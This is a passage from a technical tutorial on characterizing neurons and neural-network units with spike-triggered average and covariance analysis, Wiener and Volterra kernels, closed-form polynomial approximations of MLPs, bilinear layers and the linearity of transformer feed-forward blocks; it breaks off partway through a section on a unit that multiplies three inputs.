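Schwartz and colleagues tried the two statistics on three model neurons, using Gaussian stimuli. Each stimulus gave random values to a row of 8 pixels over 6 time steps. Stimuli and filters therefore have 48 dimensions, and each filter can be drawn as a 6-by-8 grid. The simulation computed a firing rate from each stimulus and generated spikes at random at that rate. In the table, ⌊u⌋ means u if u is positive and zero otherwise.

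| Model neuron | Firing rate is proportional to | Stimuli | Spikes | Spikes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | ⌊k₁·x⌋² | 50,000 | 1,891 | 39 |
| Complex cell | (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)² | 50,000 | 4,298 | 90 |
| Divisive normalization | (1 + ⌊k₁·x⌋²) / (1 + (k₂·x)² + 0.4(k₃·x)²) | 250,000 | 30,444 | 634 |

Simple and complex cells are two classes of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process visual input. A simple cell responds to a bright or dark feature at a particular position, while a complex cell responds to local contrast regardless of its exact position or which side is bright.

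**Simple cell.** The STA recovered the filter. The eigenvalues declined gradually around 1 and the eigenvectors had no visible structure, as expected for a neuron whose only filter the STA had already recovered. If Schwartz and colleagues had subtracted the STA instead of removing its direction, the filter would have appeared again, because the half-squaring rule lowers the variance along a filter of length 1 from 1 to 0.45.

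The complex cell is a 48-dimensional version of the energy unit, and its STA was also close to zero. Two eigenvalues were much larger than the others, and their eigenvectors spanned the same plane as the two model filters. For perpendicular filters of equal length, both eigenvalues should theoretically be 2.

In the divisive normalization neuron, one filter (k₁) drives the response and two others (k₂ and k₃) suppress it by dividing it. Because k₁ contributes only when its output is positive, it shifts the mean of the stimuli that trigger spikes, and the STA recovered it. Two eigenvalues of the spike-triggered covariance were clearly below the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned approximately the same plane as k₂ and k₃. A stimulus with a large positive or negative component along k₂ is unlikely to trigger a spike, so the stimuli that trigger spikes cluster around zero in that direction.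 If the filters are perpendicular and have length 1, the formula implies variances of about 0.56 along k₂ and 0.73 along k₃.

In a related simulation, Simoncelli and colleagues squared the output of the driving filter and used only one suppressive filter. The STC, computed from 200,000 stimuli and 8,000 spikes, had one raised and one lowered eigenvalue.

### Separating relevant directions from chance

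With a finite number of spikes, the eigenvalues would scatter around 1 even if the neuron did not respond to its stimulus. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, gives the approximate range. In the 47 dimensions that remain after removing the STA, chance spreads the eigenvalues from about 0.71 to 1.34 with 1,891 spikes, but only from 0.92 to 1.08 with 30,444. The simple cell's eigenvalues decline smoothly, as we would expect from such scatter.

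Schwartz and colleagues decide how many directions to accept with a nested test:

1. Shift the whole spike train in time by a random amount relative to the stimuli. This breaks the link between stimuli and spikes but preserves the pattern of the spikes.
2. Compute the STA and the STC from the shifted data, and note the largest and smallest eigenvalues.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to find the ranges that contain 95% of the largest eigenvalues and 95% of the smallest.
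4. If the neuron's own largest and smallest eigenvalues fall inside these ranges, stop. Otherwise accept the direction that deviates most, remove it from all the stimuli, and return to step 1.

The experimenter has to repeat the test after each accepted direction because the range expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions left. In one example, the data ruled out zero and two suppressive directions but were consistent with four. The same random shifts can be used to test the STA, by comparing its length with the lengths that arise by chance. For a network unit and independent inputs, shuffling the activations among the inputs can replace the random shifts.

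Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck used random shifts on data from the fly neuron H1, with about 8,000 well-separated spikes and a 200-dimensional stimulus. They expressed each eigenvalue as the change in variance relative to the stimulus variance. In the shifted data, changes larger than 0.1 occurred about 1% of the time and changes larger than 0.13 only 0.01% of the time. This sharp drop-off made four significant directions easy to identify, and they were already clear with about half of the spikes.

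Samengo and Gollisch replace the time shifts with random rotations. If a set of directions is irrelevant, the stimuli that trigger spikes should have no preferred orientation within it, so rotating each stimulus randomly within those directions should leave the eigenvalues about the same. In a simulation with 20 dimensions, this test correctly found two relevant directions from only 50 spikes, although no gap between the eigenvalues was visible. Detecting a direction takes much less data than measuring it accurately.

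### Estimating the nonlinearity

Once the directions are known, the experimenter can estimate N. Let u be the filter outputs for a stimulus. By Bayes' rule,

P(spike | u) ∝ P(u | spike) / P(u).

To estimate N, the experimenter computes u for every stimulus, makes one histogram for all stimuli and another for those that triggered spikes, and divides the second by the first bin by bin. This works even if N is discontinuous, as long as the stimuli that triggered spikes differ enough in mean or variance from the full set to reveal the filters.

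For the simple cell, the ratio gave a curve that rises only on the positive side. The complex cell needs a two-dimensional histogram, with one axis per eigenvector. Its true N is a bowl-shaped surface that is zero at the center and rises equally in all directions. For the divisive neuron, Schwartz and colleagues plotted the STA's output against that of one suppressive direction and obtained a saddle-shaped surface. The firing rate rises as the STA's output grows and falls as the suppressive output moves away from zero in either direction.

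For a network unit, the average activation in each bin replaces the ratio. As filters are added, the data soon become too sparse to fill the histogram. With ten bins per filter, the four directions of H1 would give 10,000 bins, more than the number of spikes in that recording.

### How many spikes the estimates need

The angle between an estimated filter and the true one is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of stimulus dimensions (pixels) and n is the number of spikes. Quadrupling the number of spikes halves the angle, and doubling the number of pixels doubles the number of spikes needed for the same accuracy.

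Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, worked out the constants. For a neuron with one filter and Gaussian stimuli of variance 1, the typical errors in radians are

- STA: √((d − 1)/n) / s, where s is the distance by which the mean shifts along the filter;
- STC: √((d − 1)/n) · √v / |v − 1|, where v is the variance of the spike-drawing stimuli along the filter.

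For the simulated simple cell, s is about 1.6, so the expected error is about 6 degrees. For a neuron with several filters, we can apply the STC formula to each direction to estimate how far it tilts out of the true subspace. This gives about 8 degrees for the complex cell. For the divisive neuron, again assuming perpendicular filters of length 1, it gives about 4 degrees for k₂ and 7 degrees for k₃. The weaker suppressive direction, k₃, is therefore hardly more accurate than the complex cell's directions, even though the divisive neuron fired seven times as many spikes. Accuracy falls quickly as v approaches 1. A direction with a variance of 1.1 needs 55 times as many spikes as one with a variance of 2 to reach the same accuracy.

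An experimenter does not know s or v in advance, so Schwartz and colleagues suggest running a pilot experiment and then bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded data and measuring how much the estimate varies among them. They tested this on the divisive neuron with up to 409,600 stimuli and 1,000 random samples for each amount of data. Once the errors were small, the variation followed the √(d/n) curve, so an experimenter could extrapolate the curve to plan a longer recording. Bootstrapping would not reveal an estimate that is consistently wrong, because it measures only random error. Paninski warns that the formulas do not hold if the number of dimensions, d, grows along with n.

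The STA is not always the most accurate estimator, even with Gaussian noise. Paninski compared it with a search for the direction whose filter output changes the probability of a spike the most. For simulated neurons with a step nonlinearity, the search had a slightly smaller error than the STA, but the simulations used only 3 dimensions and 80 stimuli.

Schwartz and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, based on experiments in V1, that characterizing a real neuron well typically takes at least 100 spikes per dimension. *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (Rust, Schwartz and colleagues, 2005) reports those experiments, which accepted neurons with at least 50 spikes per dimension and had 229 on average. The simulated simple and complex cells both have fewer than 100 spikes per dimension and still give usable filters, but they have no weak filters to find. Rust and colleagues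 examined how the number of significant filters depended on the amount of data for three neurons with 143,000 to 230,000 spikes each. Because more spikes can reveal more filters, they treat their filter counts as lower bounds.

The same law applies to a network unit, with the number of inputs in place of the number of spikes. Suppose a unit behaves like the graded unit but receives all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Estimating its filter to within 5 degrees takes about 140,000 noise images, which a small network can process quickly. For color images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, the same accuracy takes about 27 million images. The covariance matrix would then have over 22 billion entries, so STC is practical only for smaller images or after reducing the number of dimensions.

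### Recovering a subspace but not its filters

Even with unlimited data, the STA and STC identify the subspace that the filters span, and not the filters themselves. Schwartz and colleagues demonstrate this with a neuron whose firing rate is proportional to

⌊k₁·x⌋² + ⌊k₂·x⌋².

Unlike the complex cell, this neuron responds to each filter's pattern but not to its negative. If k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the STA points along k₁ + k₂, and the STC gives a variance of 2 along k₁ − k₂. Both recovered directions lie at 45 degrees to the true filters, but together they span the same plane as the filters. A model built on them can therefore predict the neuron's responses perfectly if N has the right shape for these directions.

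The pictures can mislead anyone who interprets them as the neuron's parts. In another simulation, Schwartz and colleagues added up the half-squared outputs of four filters with different orientations. The STA was a spot with a surround of the opposite sign and had no orientation. Anyone who saw only the STA would conclude that the neuron detects spots, although all four filters were selective for oriented patterns. A version with overlapping filters, a fifth filter and a subtracted surround gave an STA much like those of real retinal ganglion cells. The method also makes the remaining directions perpendicular to the STA and to each other, whether or not the neuron's filters are.

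Samengo and Gollisch show the same ambiguity for a neuron whose response depends only on the distance from the center of a two-dimensional plane. With 5,000 spikes, neither eigenvector matched either of the model's filters, but each filter coincided with its projection onto the plane of the two eigenvectors. The analysis had therefore recovered the plane containing the filters, although comparing the eigenvectors with the filters one by one would have suggested that it had failed.

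### The complex cell under activation maximization

Activation maximization would handle the complex cell differently. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the search may use only inputs of length c. The activation (k₁·x)² + (k₂·x)² is then the squared length of the part of x that lies in the plane of the filters. It reaches its maximum, c², at

x = c(cos θ · k₁ + sin θ · k₂)

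for every angle θ, so the maxima form a circle, as they do for the energy unit.

The random starting image determines which point on the circle the search returns. The gradient is twice the part of x that lies in the plane, so each step makes that part larger without changing its direction. In the simulated cell, one filter is a symmetric pattern of stripes and the other an antisymmetric one, so changing θ slides the stripes sideways. A single optimized image shows stripes at one position, and a viewer could easily conclude that the unit needs them there. STC returns two directions that span the plane, and the histogram then shows that the response is the same all the way around the circle, so the position of the stripes does not matter.

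Two searches from different random images almost always end at different points on the circle, and any two different points span the plane unless they are opposite each other. At 2,560 steps per search, two searches take about 5,000 evaluations of the unit and its gradient, compared with the 50,000 stimuli in the simulation. Activation maximization can therefore find the plane with fewer evaluations if the researcher repeats the search and treats the images as directions. The researcher still has to sample other inputs to learn how the activation changes between the center and the circle.

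This shortcut works only if the two filters have exactly equal weights. If the activation is (k₁·x)² + 0.8(k₂·x)², the only maxima are ck₁ and −ck₁. A search that runs to completion ends at one of them from almost any starting image, even though k₂ contributes 44% of the average activation. Under STC, the variances along the two filters are 2.11 and 1.89, so both stand out.

Suppression is even harder to detect from the input that maximizes activation. For the divisive neuron with perpendicular filters of length 1, the input of length c with the highest activation is ck₁, and neither suppressive filter responds to it. Searching for the lowest activation returns ck₂ or −ck₂. Neither search reveals k₃, although it also reduces the response to most inputs.

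## Wiener kernels computed from the weights of a small network

The spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) identify the directions that affect a unit's activation, but predicting that activation requires a separate estimate of N. Wiener kernels combine the two steps because they are the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates f(x) directly. For a small network, a researcher can calculate them from the weights without running the network on any input.

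### The Volterra series and Wiener's version of it

The Volterra series writes a response function as a polynomial in its inputs:

f(x) = h₀ + Σ h₁(i) xᵢ + ½ Σ h₂(i, j) xᵢxⱼ + ⅙ Σ h₃(i, j, k) xᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The Volterra kernels are the coefficients h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. The first-order kernel has one entry for each input, the second-order kernel one for each pair, and the third-order kernel one for each triple. For a neuron, the inputs are usually the values of a stimulus at successive past moments. In *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System*, Miller, Vildavski and Norcia (2008) measure an interaction as the response to two pulses together minus the sum of the responses to each alone. For example, the unit f(x) = x₁x₂ gives 1 for the input (1, 1) but 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its only nonzero kernel entry is the one for the pair x₁ and x₂.

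Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall explain in *Single neuron computation* that the terms of this series are not independent. A quadratic term such as x² is never negative, so it raises the average response, as the constant term does. Cubic terms similarly overlap with linear ones. For example, a unit with one input and f(x) = x³ has a first-order Volterra kernel of zero, yet the straight line that fits it best under standard Gaussian input is 3x, which explains 60% of the variance. An experimenter who fitted only a line would report a slope of 3, then have to change it to 0 after adding a cubic term.

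Wiener removed the overlap by subtracting from each term the part that lower orders can already explain. Under Gaussian input with variance 1, x² becomes x² − 1 and x³ becomes x³ − 3x. These are the Hermite polynomials, and each is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. The cubic unit is then 3x + (x³ − 3x), and its slope stays at 3 whether or not the experimenter includes the second part. With many inputs the expansion is

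f(x) = g₀ + Σ g₁(i) xᵢ + ½ Σ g₂(i, j)(xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ) + …,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and the g's are the Wiener kernels. Because the orders are uncorrelated, the experimenter can estimate each one separately, and the variances they explain add up.

Wiener kernels have the disadvantage that they depend on the noise as well as on the unit. If the noise has variance σ², the best linear fit to x³ is 3σ²x, so doubling the contrast of the stimuli quadruples the slope but doesn't change the unit's Volterra kernels.

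### Estimating the kernels by cross-correlation

To estimate a Wiener kernel, the experimenter multiplies the response by a polynomial in the stimulus and averages over many stimuli. For standard Gaussian input,

g₀ = E[f(x)], g₁ = E[f(x) x] and g₂ = E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)].

For noise of variance σ², σ²I replaces I, and the experimenter divides the averages for g₁ and g₂ by σ² and σ⁴. The previous section used these same averages for units with negative activations. By Stein's lemma, g₁ is the unit's average gradient and g₂ its average Hessian, so both lead back to the earlier statistics:

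a = g₁ / g₀ and C = I + g₂ / g₀ − aaᵀ

The STA is therefore the first kernel divided by the mean activation. The STC contains the second kernel but also subtracts aaᵀ, and this subtraction hid the exponential unit's filter in the previous section.

The kernels also give a predicted response to any input. The energy unit, x₁² + x₂², has g₀ = 2, g₁ = 0 and g₂ = diag(2, 2, 0). Putting these into the expansion gives 2 + (x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1), which simplifies to the unit's response function. For most units the expansion has infinitely many terms, and the accuracy of a truncated prediction depends on how much of the response the first few orders explain.

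### A single rectified unit

The graded unit of the first section is f(x) = max(0, w·x), where the filter w has length 1. If x is standard Gaussian, then the scalar z = w·x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and every average we need is an integral over z, weighted by its density φ.

1. The mean activation is the integral of zφ(z) from 0 to infinity, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
2. The mean squared activation is ½, because z² averages 1 and only half of all inputs activate the unit. The variance is therefore ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.
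3. The first kernel is c₁w, where c₁ is the average of z·max(0, z), which is ½.
4. The second kernel is c₂wwᵀ, where c₂ is the average of (z² − 1)·max(0, z). This is 2/√(2π) − 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.
5. The linear term, c₁z, has variance c₁² = ¼. The quadratic term, ½c₂(z² − 1), has variance c₂²/2 = 1/(4π), because z² − 1 has variance 2.

The same calculation for the next two orders completes the table.

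| Order | Coefficient | Variance explained | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.0796 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.399 | 0.0066 | 1.9% |

The first two orders together explain 96.7% of the variance. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives the same numbers differently. For two Gaussian inputs with correlation ρ, it expands the average product of the two rectified outputs as 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) plus higher powers of ρ. The coefficients of ρ and ρ² are the variances of the linear and quadratic terms.

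The quadratic approximation is 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z². It fits well on average but has the wrong shape. The unit outputs zero for every negative z, while the approximation falls to −0.11 near z = −1.25 and then rises again, reaching 0.49 at z = −3. For large positive z it grows too fast, giving 7.7 instead of 5 at z = 5. Such inputs are rare under Gaussian noise, so these errors hardly affect the explained variance, but they would matter if the unit's real inputs were often that extreme. The 96.7% also depends on the threshold being at zero. With a higher threshold, higher-order terms account for more of the response.

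### Kernels without sampling

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, extend this kind of calculation to whole networks with one hidden layer. ("MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers.) Each output of such a network is a weighted sum of hidden neurons:

f(x) = Σ vⱼ φⱼ + constant, with φⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The calculation is possible because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian, so the average of a hidden neuron's activation over all 784 pixels of an image reduces to an integral over one variable. For averages that also involve individual pixels, Belrose and Rigg split each pixel into a part proportional to the neuron's weighted sum and a remainder that is independent of the sum and can be averaged separately. They give exact formulas for the rectifier and for GELU, a smooth version of the rectifier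 common in language models. For other nonlinear functions, a computer can evaluate the one-dimensional integrals to high precision.

For rectifiers and standard Gaussian input, the first two kernels are short enough to write out:

g₁ = Σ vⱼ Φ(tⱼ) wⱼ and g₂ = Σ vⱼ (φ(tⱼ)/|wⱼ|) wⱼwⱼᵀ, with tⱼ = bⱼ/|wⱼ|

Here φ(tⱼ) is the Gaussian density at tⱼ, and Φ(tⱼ) is the fraction of inputs that activate neuron j. The first kernel sums the hidden neurons' filters, each weighted by the neuron's effect on the output and by how often the neuron is active. In the second kernel, a neuron contributes more if many inputs fall near its threshold, where the slope of its response changes. With a single neuron and no bias, the formulas reproduce the values ½ and 0.399 from the table.

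Belrose and Rigg describe their results as the linear and quadratic functions with the lowest mean squared error. When the inputs follow a single Gaussian, these functions are Wiener expansions cut off after the first or second order. Because the orders are uncorrelated, dropping the higher ones leaves the best polynomial of the remaining degree. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) also uses this property for functions of one Gaussian variable. The same argument holds for correlated inputs once the researcher transforms them to be independent.

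Calculating the kernels removes the sampling error but requires access to the weights. One pass through the weights gives the exact filter of the 784-pixel graded unit. Estimating that filter in the previous section took about 140,000 noise images.

### Handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a rectifier network with one hidden layer, trained to classify MNIST handwritten digits. They fitted a linear and a quadratic approximation to copies of the network saved at many points during training. They assumed the inputs came from a mixture of ten Gaussians rather than a single one, with each Gaussian matching the mean and covariance of the real images of one digit. They chose MNIST partly because people find it hard to distinguish real digits from samples of such a mixture. With a mixture, the approximations are still the best polynomials of their degree, but the Hermite terms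 are no longer uncorrelated, so the results are not strictly Wiener expansions.

At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg measured this on samples from the mixture they assumed for the inputs, so it does not measure the approximation's error on real digits.

The fits also changed in a characteristic order during training:

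- In the first few hundred steps, both approximations improved, so the network was becoming simpler. This phase disappeared when Belrose and Rigg compared the class probabilities instead of the raw outputs.
- Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the linear approximation began to get much worse, and it continued to do so until about step 4,000. The quadratic approximation stayed about equally good over the same period. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a quadratic phase, in which the network learns to use relations between pairs of pixels.

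In a longer run, they displayed the linear coefficients and the leading eigenvector of the quadratic kernel for the digit 3 as images. Both looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps, and later developed visual artifacts as the network overfitted its training images.

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the network uses the directions found by the linear approximation. The approximation's coefficients form a table of 784 pixels by ten digits, and a singular value decomposition turns this table into ten perpendicular input directions, ranked by how strongly they affect the outputs. They removed the strongest directions from every test image and ran the original network on what was left. Its accuracy fell below 50% after they removed four directions and was close to chance after ten, although people could still read the digits.

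With all ten directions removed, the linear approximation gives every image the same scores, so any remaining accuracy would have to come from the network's nonlinear part. Accuracy is near chance, which suggests that the nonlinear part depends on these directions too. Because the network was not trained on images with missing directions, a natural control would be to remove ten other directions, such as those along which the images vary most.

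### Limits of the closed form

The quadratic results on digits did require sampling. A quadratic function of 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products, and fitting them under a mixture of Gaussians requires solving a system of equations with about 95 billion coefficients. The system is trivial under standard Gaussian noise because the Hermite terms are uncorrelated. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the exact solution for standard noise and fine-tuned it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. They recommend the same approach for inputs that no Gaussian describes well.

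Higher orders quickly become impractical. The nth kernel has dⁿ entries for d inputs, so the third kernel of a single output would have about 482 million entries for these small images, or 81 million after merging duplicates. Belrose and Rigg consider the second order the highest feasible for networks with tens of thousands of inputs per layer. If a quadratic fits such a network badly, their method alone offers little help.

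The derivation also covers only one hidden layer at a time. A rectifier's outputs are never negative and often exactly zero, so the second layer's input isn't Gaussian even when the network's input is. One method that handles deeper layers is *nn2poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2024), which converts a whole network into one polynomial by replacing each nonlinear function with its Taylor expansion around zero and combining the results layer by layer. This resembles a Volterra series more than a Wiener expansion, because a Taylor expansion matches the function near one point instead of on average over the inputs. The nonlinear function must also be differentiable at zero, which the plain rectifier is not. The polynomial's degree multiplies with every layer, so the researcher has to cap it. The polynomial matches the network accurately only if the weights stay within limits during training,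 which excludes most existing networks. Morala and colleagues recommend the method for tables of data with named variables, where a statistician can interpret the coefficients.

*Toward Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks from Volterra Convolution Perspective* (2021) gives one procedure that calculates approximate Volterra kernels from a convolutional network's weights and another that infers them when the weights are hidden. A survey table in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) lists earlier work from 1991, 1994 and 1997 that connected neural networks with Volterra kernels.

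### Bilinear layers, where the quadratic is exact

A different solution is to build networks whose layers are quadratic to begin with. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its input for each hidden neuron and multiplies them: (w·x)(v·x). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that any output of such a layer, or any weighted sum of its outputs, has the form

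f(x) = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(uᵢ·x)²,

where Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights, and λᵢ and uᵢ are its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Without biases, the Wiener expansion ends at the second order: g₁ is zero and g₂ is 2Q. There is no approximation error, and the formula holds for any input, not only for Gaussian noise. The energy unit is an example with two eigenvalues of 1. Like a complex cell, each squared term responds equally to a pattern and to its negative.

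Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear networks on handwritten digits and decomposed Q for each digit. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

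They also tested the method on a task whose rule they knew. An image counted as "true" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or that picture with light and dark reversed. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture, so the method recovered the relevant direction without any stimuli. They trained a bilinear network for this test because the method does not work on the conventional network in which other researchers originally had to find the rule.

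The main restriction is the need for a special architecture. Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as conventional ones for equal training time and a slightly worse loss for equal data, but widely used models have other nonlinear functions. Even in a bilinear model, the researcher has to choose which output direction to analyze. For language models, Pearce and colleagues used directions from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activity into features, each active on few inputs. When a feature was active, the top two eigenvectors usually predicted its activation with a correlation above 0.75.

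### Layers of language models

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers cannot add Gaussian noise to a token. But the model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which its layers then update in turn. Researchers can therefore treat one MLP layer as the system and its input vector as the stimulus. The resulting kernels describe the layer's response to this internal vector, so relating them to words takes a further step.

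Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured the first-order part for all 36 MLP layers of three small models: GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. The stimuli were vectors that occurred as each model processed Wikipedia articles. Whipp computed the exact least-squares linear fit for each layer and tested it on held-out vectors. The fit explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance, with no consistent trend from early to late layers. It explained 95% in GPT-2's second layer but only 45% in Pythia's, although the two models have the same size and nonlinear function. Each model's profile across layers changed little when the text was a novel or a book of mathematical puzzles.

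Whipp then added a quadratic correction made of 16 products of weighted sums. It usually explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance, and never more than 13. These figures are hard to compare with the 23% that the quadratic term explains for a single rectifier, because an MLP layer of GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden neurons. Each can contribute its own direction to the second kernel, so 16 products may miss most of it. Whipp notes that a correction with more products might explain more.

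In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to what a linear fit leaves unexplained in GPT-2. Balogh reduced the inputs to their 50 main directions and used the 10% of tokens that the linear fit predicted worst. On held-out tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Balogh's explanation is that some neurons work like switches that turn on special processing for certain tokens, and smooth polynomials approximate switches badly.

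A high explained variance does not guarantee a good description, because a few outputs with very large values can dominate the variance. The linear fit explained 99.6% of the variance in GPT-2's third layer, but only 16% for the median output. Explained variance also does not predict what happens when the linear fit replaces the layer. When Whipp replaced llama-160m's first layer with a linear fit that explained 96% of the variance, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 76 from a baseline of about 41.

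*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) reports the same kind of replacement in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one layer raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% for a middle layer to 513% for the first. A linear substitute can therefore replace many of the layers individually with little increase in perplexity, perhaps because a layer's output is only a small addition to the vector passed to the next layer.

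Whipp and Balogh fitted their polynomials to real internal vectors, so the coefficients are not Wiener kernels. With the method of Belrose and Rigg, a researcher could instead calculate the kernels for Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) suggests that this would miss important structure, because a simple description of a layer can depend on properties of the real vectors beyond their mean and covariance. Boix-Adsera trained small networks to imitate the middle MLP layer of each of three language models, using either real internal vectors or Gaussian ones matched in this way. Some of the imitators had many hidden neurons but used only a few for each input. These sparse imitators sometimes matched an ordinary one on real vectors while using an eighth as many active neurons, but they had no significant advantage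 on Gaussian vectors.

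## Sharply thresholded and high-order units

The first two Wiener orders explain 96.7% of the variance of a rectified unit with a threshold of zero, which half of all noise inputs activate. Many units in trained networks, such as sparse autoencoder features, are active much more rarely, and some respond only to a combination of features. A Wiener series cut off after the second order describes such units poorly. The spike-triggered average (STA) and spike-triggered covariance (STC) often still find the right directions because they do not assume a particular shape for N, but they fail for some units too.

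### A rectified unit with a high threshold

Take f(x) = max(0, w·x − 3), where w has length 1 and x is standard Gaussian noise. As before, z = w·x is a single Gaussian variable with density φ. Let Q be the probability that z exceeds 3. Then φ(3) = 0.004432 and Q = 0.001350, so the unit is active on 0.135% of inputs. The other averages are integrals from 3 upward:

1. The mean activation is φ(3) − 3Q, or 0.000382.
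2. The mean squared activation is 10Q − 3φ(3), or 0.0002034. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.0002033.
3. The first kernel is c₁w, where c₁ is the average slope of the response. The slope is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere, so c₁ = Q.
4. The second kernel is c₂wwᵀ. The slope changes only at z = 3, where it jumps by 1, so c₂ = φ(3).
5. The linear term has variance c₁² = 0.0000018, which is 0.9% of the total. The quadratic term has variance c₂²/2 = 0.0000098, or 4.8%.

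Together the two terms explain 5.7% of the variance. The approximation also has the wrong shape. At z = 4 it gives 0.04 instead of 1, and at z = −4, where the unit is silent, it gives 0.03.

Adding higher orders improves the fit slowly. Orders three to six explain a further 14%, 26%, 26% and 12%, respectively, but their kernels have enormous numbers of coefficients. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, count about 10¹² coefficients in a fifth-order kernel for 256 inputs, of which an experimenter would have to measure about 10¹⁰ individually. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the number to measure rises to 2.5 × 10¹².

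The STA does not have this problem. The first kernel is small, but it points exactly along w, and only sampling error can tilt the estimate. The estimate is the average of f(xᵢ)xᵢ over n inputs with 784 dimensions. Along w, this average is close to Q, which is 0.00135. In each of the other 783 directions, the true value is zero and the estimate has a standard error of √(0.0002034/n). These errors combine to √(783 × 0.0002034/n), which is 0.00040 for a million inputs. The angle between the estimate and w then has a tangent of about 0.00040/0.00135, which makes it about 16 degrees.

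The same calculation for other thresholds, with the mean activation subtracted first, gives the following table.

| Threshold | Active inputs per million | Variance explained by orders 1 and 2 | STA error with a million inputs | Inputs needed for an error of 5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 96.7% | 2° | 140,000 |
| 1 | 159,000 | 80% | 3° | 280,000 |
| 2 | 22,800 | 35% | 5° | 1.1 million |
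| 3 | 1,350 | 5.7% | 16° | 11 million |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.006% | usually no estimate | 24 billion |

At threshold 5, a sample of a million inputs has about a three-in-four chance of containing none that activate the unit, in which case the average is exactly zero. The only difficulty is that active inputs are rare. Each one is more informative at a high threshold, because it must have a large component along w. Reducing the error to 5 degrees takes about 70,000 active inputs at threshold zero but only about 15,000 at threshold 3.

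Even a rough filter is useful if the nonlinearity N can take any shape. With a filter that is 16 degrees off, the best N explains about 65% of the variance of the threshold-3 unit, while a quadratic explains at most 5.7%, even with perfect kernels. The researcher should estimate N from new inputs, because each of the 1,350 active inputs pulled the estimated filter toward itself and so matches it more closely than a new input would.

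Activation maximization finds this filter with far less computation. Maximizing the sum before the rectifier gives the exact direction in one step. A search that maximizes the activation itself has to try about 740 random starting points to find one where the unit is active. As with the toy units, the optimized image does not show the threshold.

### Accuracy on average and accuracy for a given input

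In the 1970s many physiologists expected to be able to characterize almost any nonlinear system with white noise. Palm and Pöpel recall in *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems* (1985) that it was seen as a general tool that gained the most information from the fewest assumptions. But Palm and Poggio argued in *Wiener-like system identification in physiology* (1977) that the practical limits experimenters had met correspond to conceptual and mathematical problems intrinsic to the method.

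One of these problems is that a Wiener series guarantees only a small mean squared error over the noise, not a close approximation at every input. For any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, some polynomial of high enough degree does come close at every input. Franz and Schölkopf warn that a system's response to an input that is very unlikely under white noise can differ drastically from the series' prediction. The threshold-3 unit is an extreme case because every input that activates it is rare.

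The Volterra series has a different problem with the same unit. Its kernels are the unit's derivatives at the zero input, which are all zero because the unit's output is zero for every z below 3. The series therefore predicts no response to any input. The unit does have a Wiener series, which converges on average as orders are added. Franz and Schölkopf cite Palm and Poggio's *The Volterra Representation and the Wiener Expansion* (1977) for the general result that some systems have only one of the two series.

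### A unit that multiplies three inputs

The unit f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ is harder for the STA and STC. Under standard Gaussian noise, the components are independent, each averages to zero, and each has a mean square of 1. The kernels follow from multiplying these averages:

- The mean activation is E[x₁]E[x₂]E[x₃] = 0.
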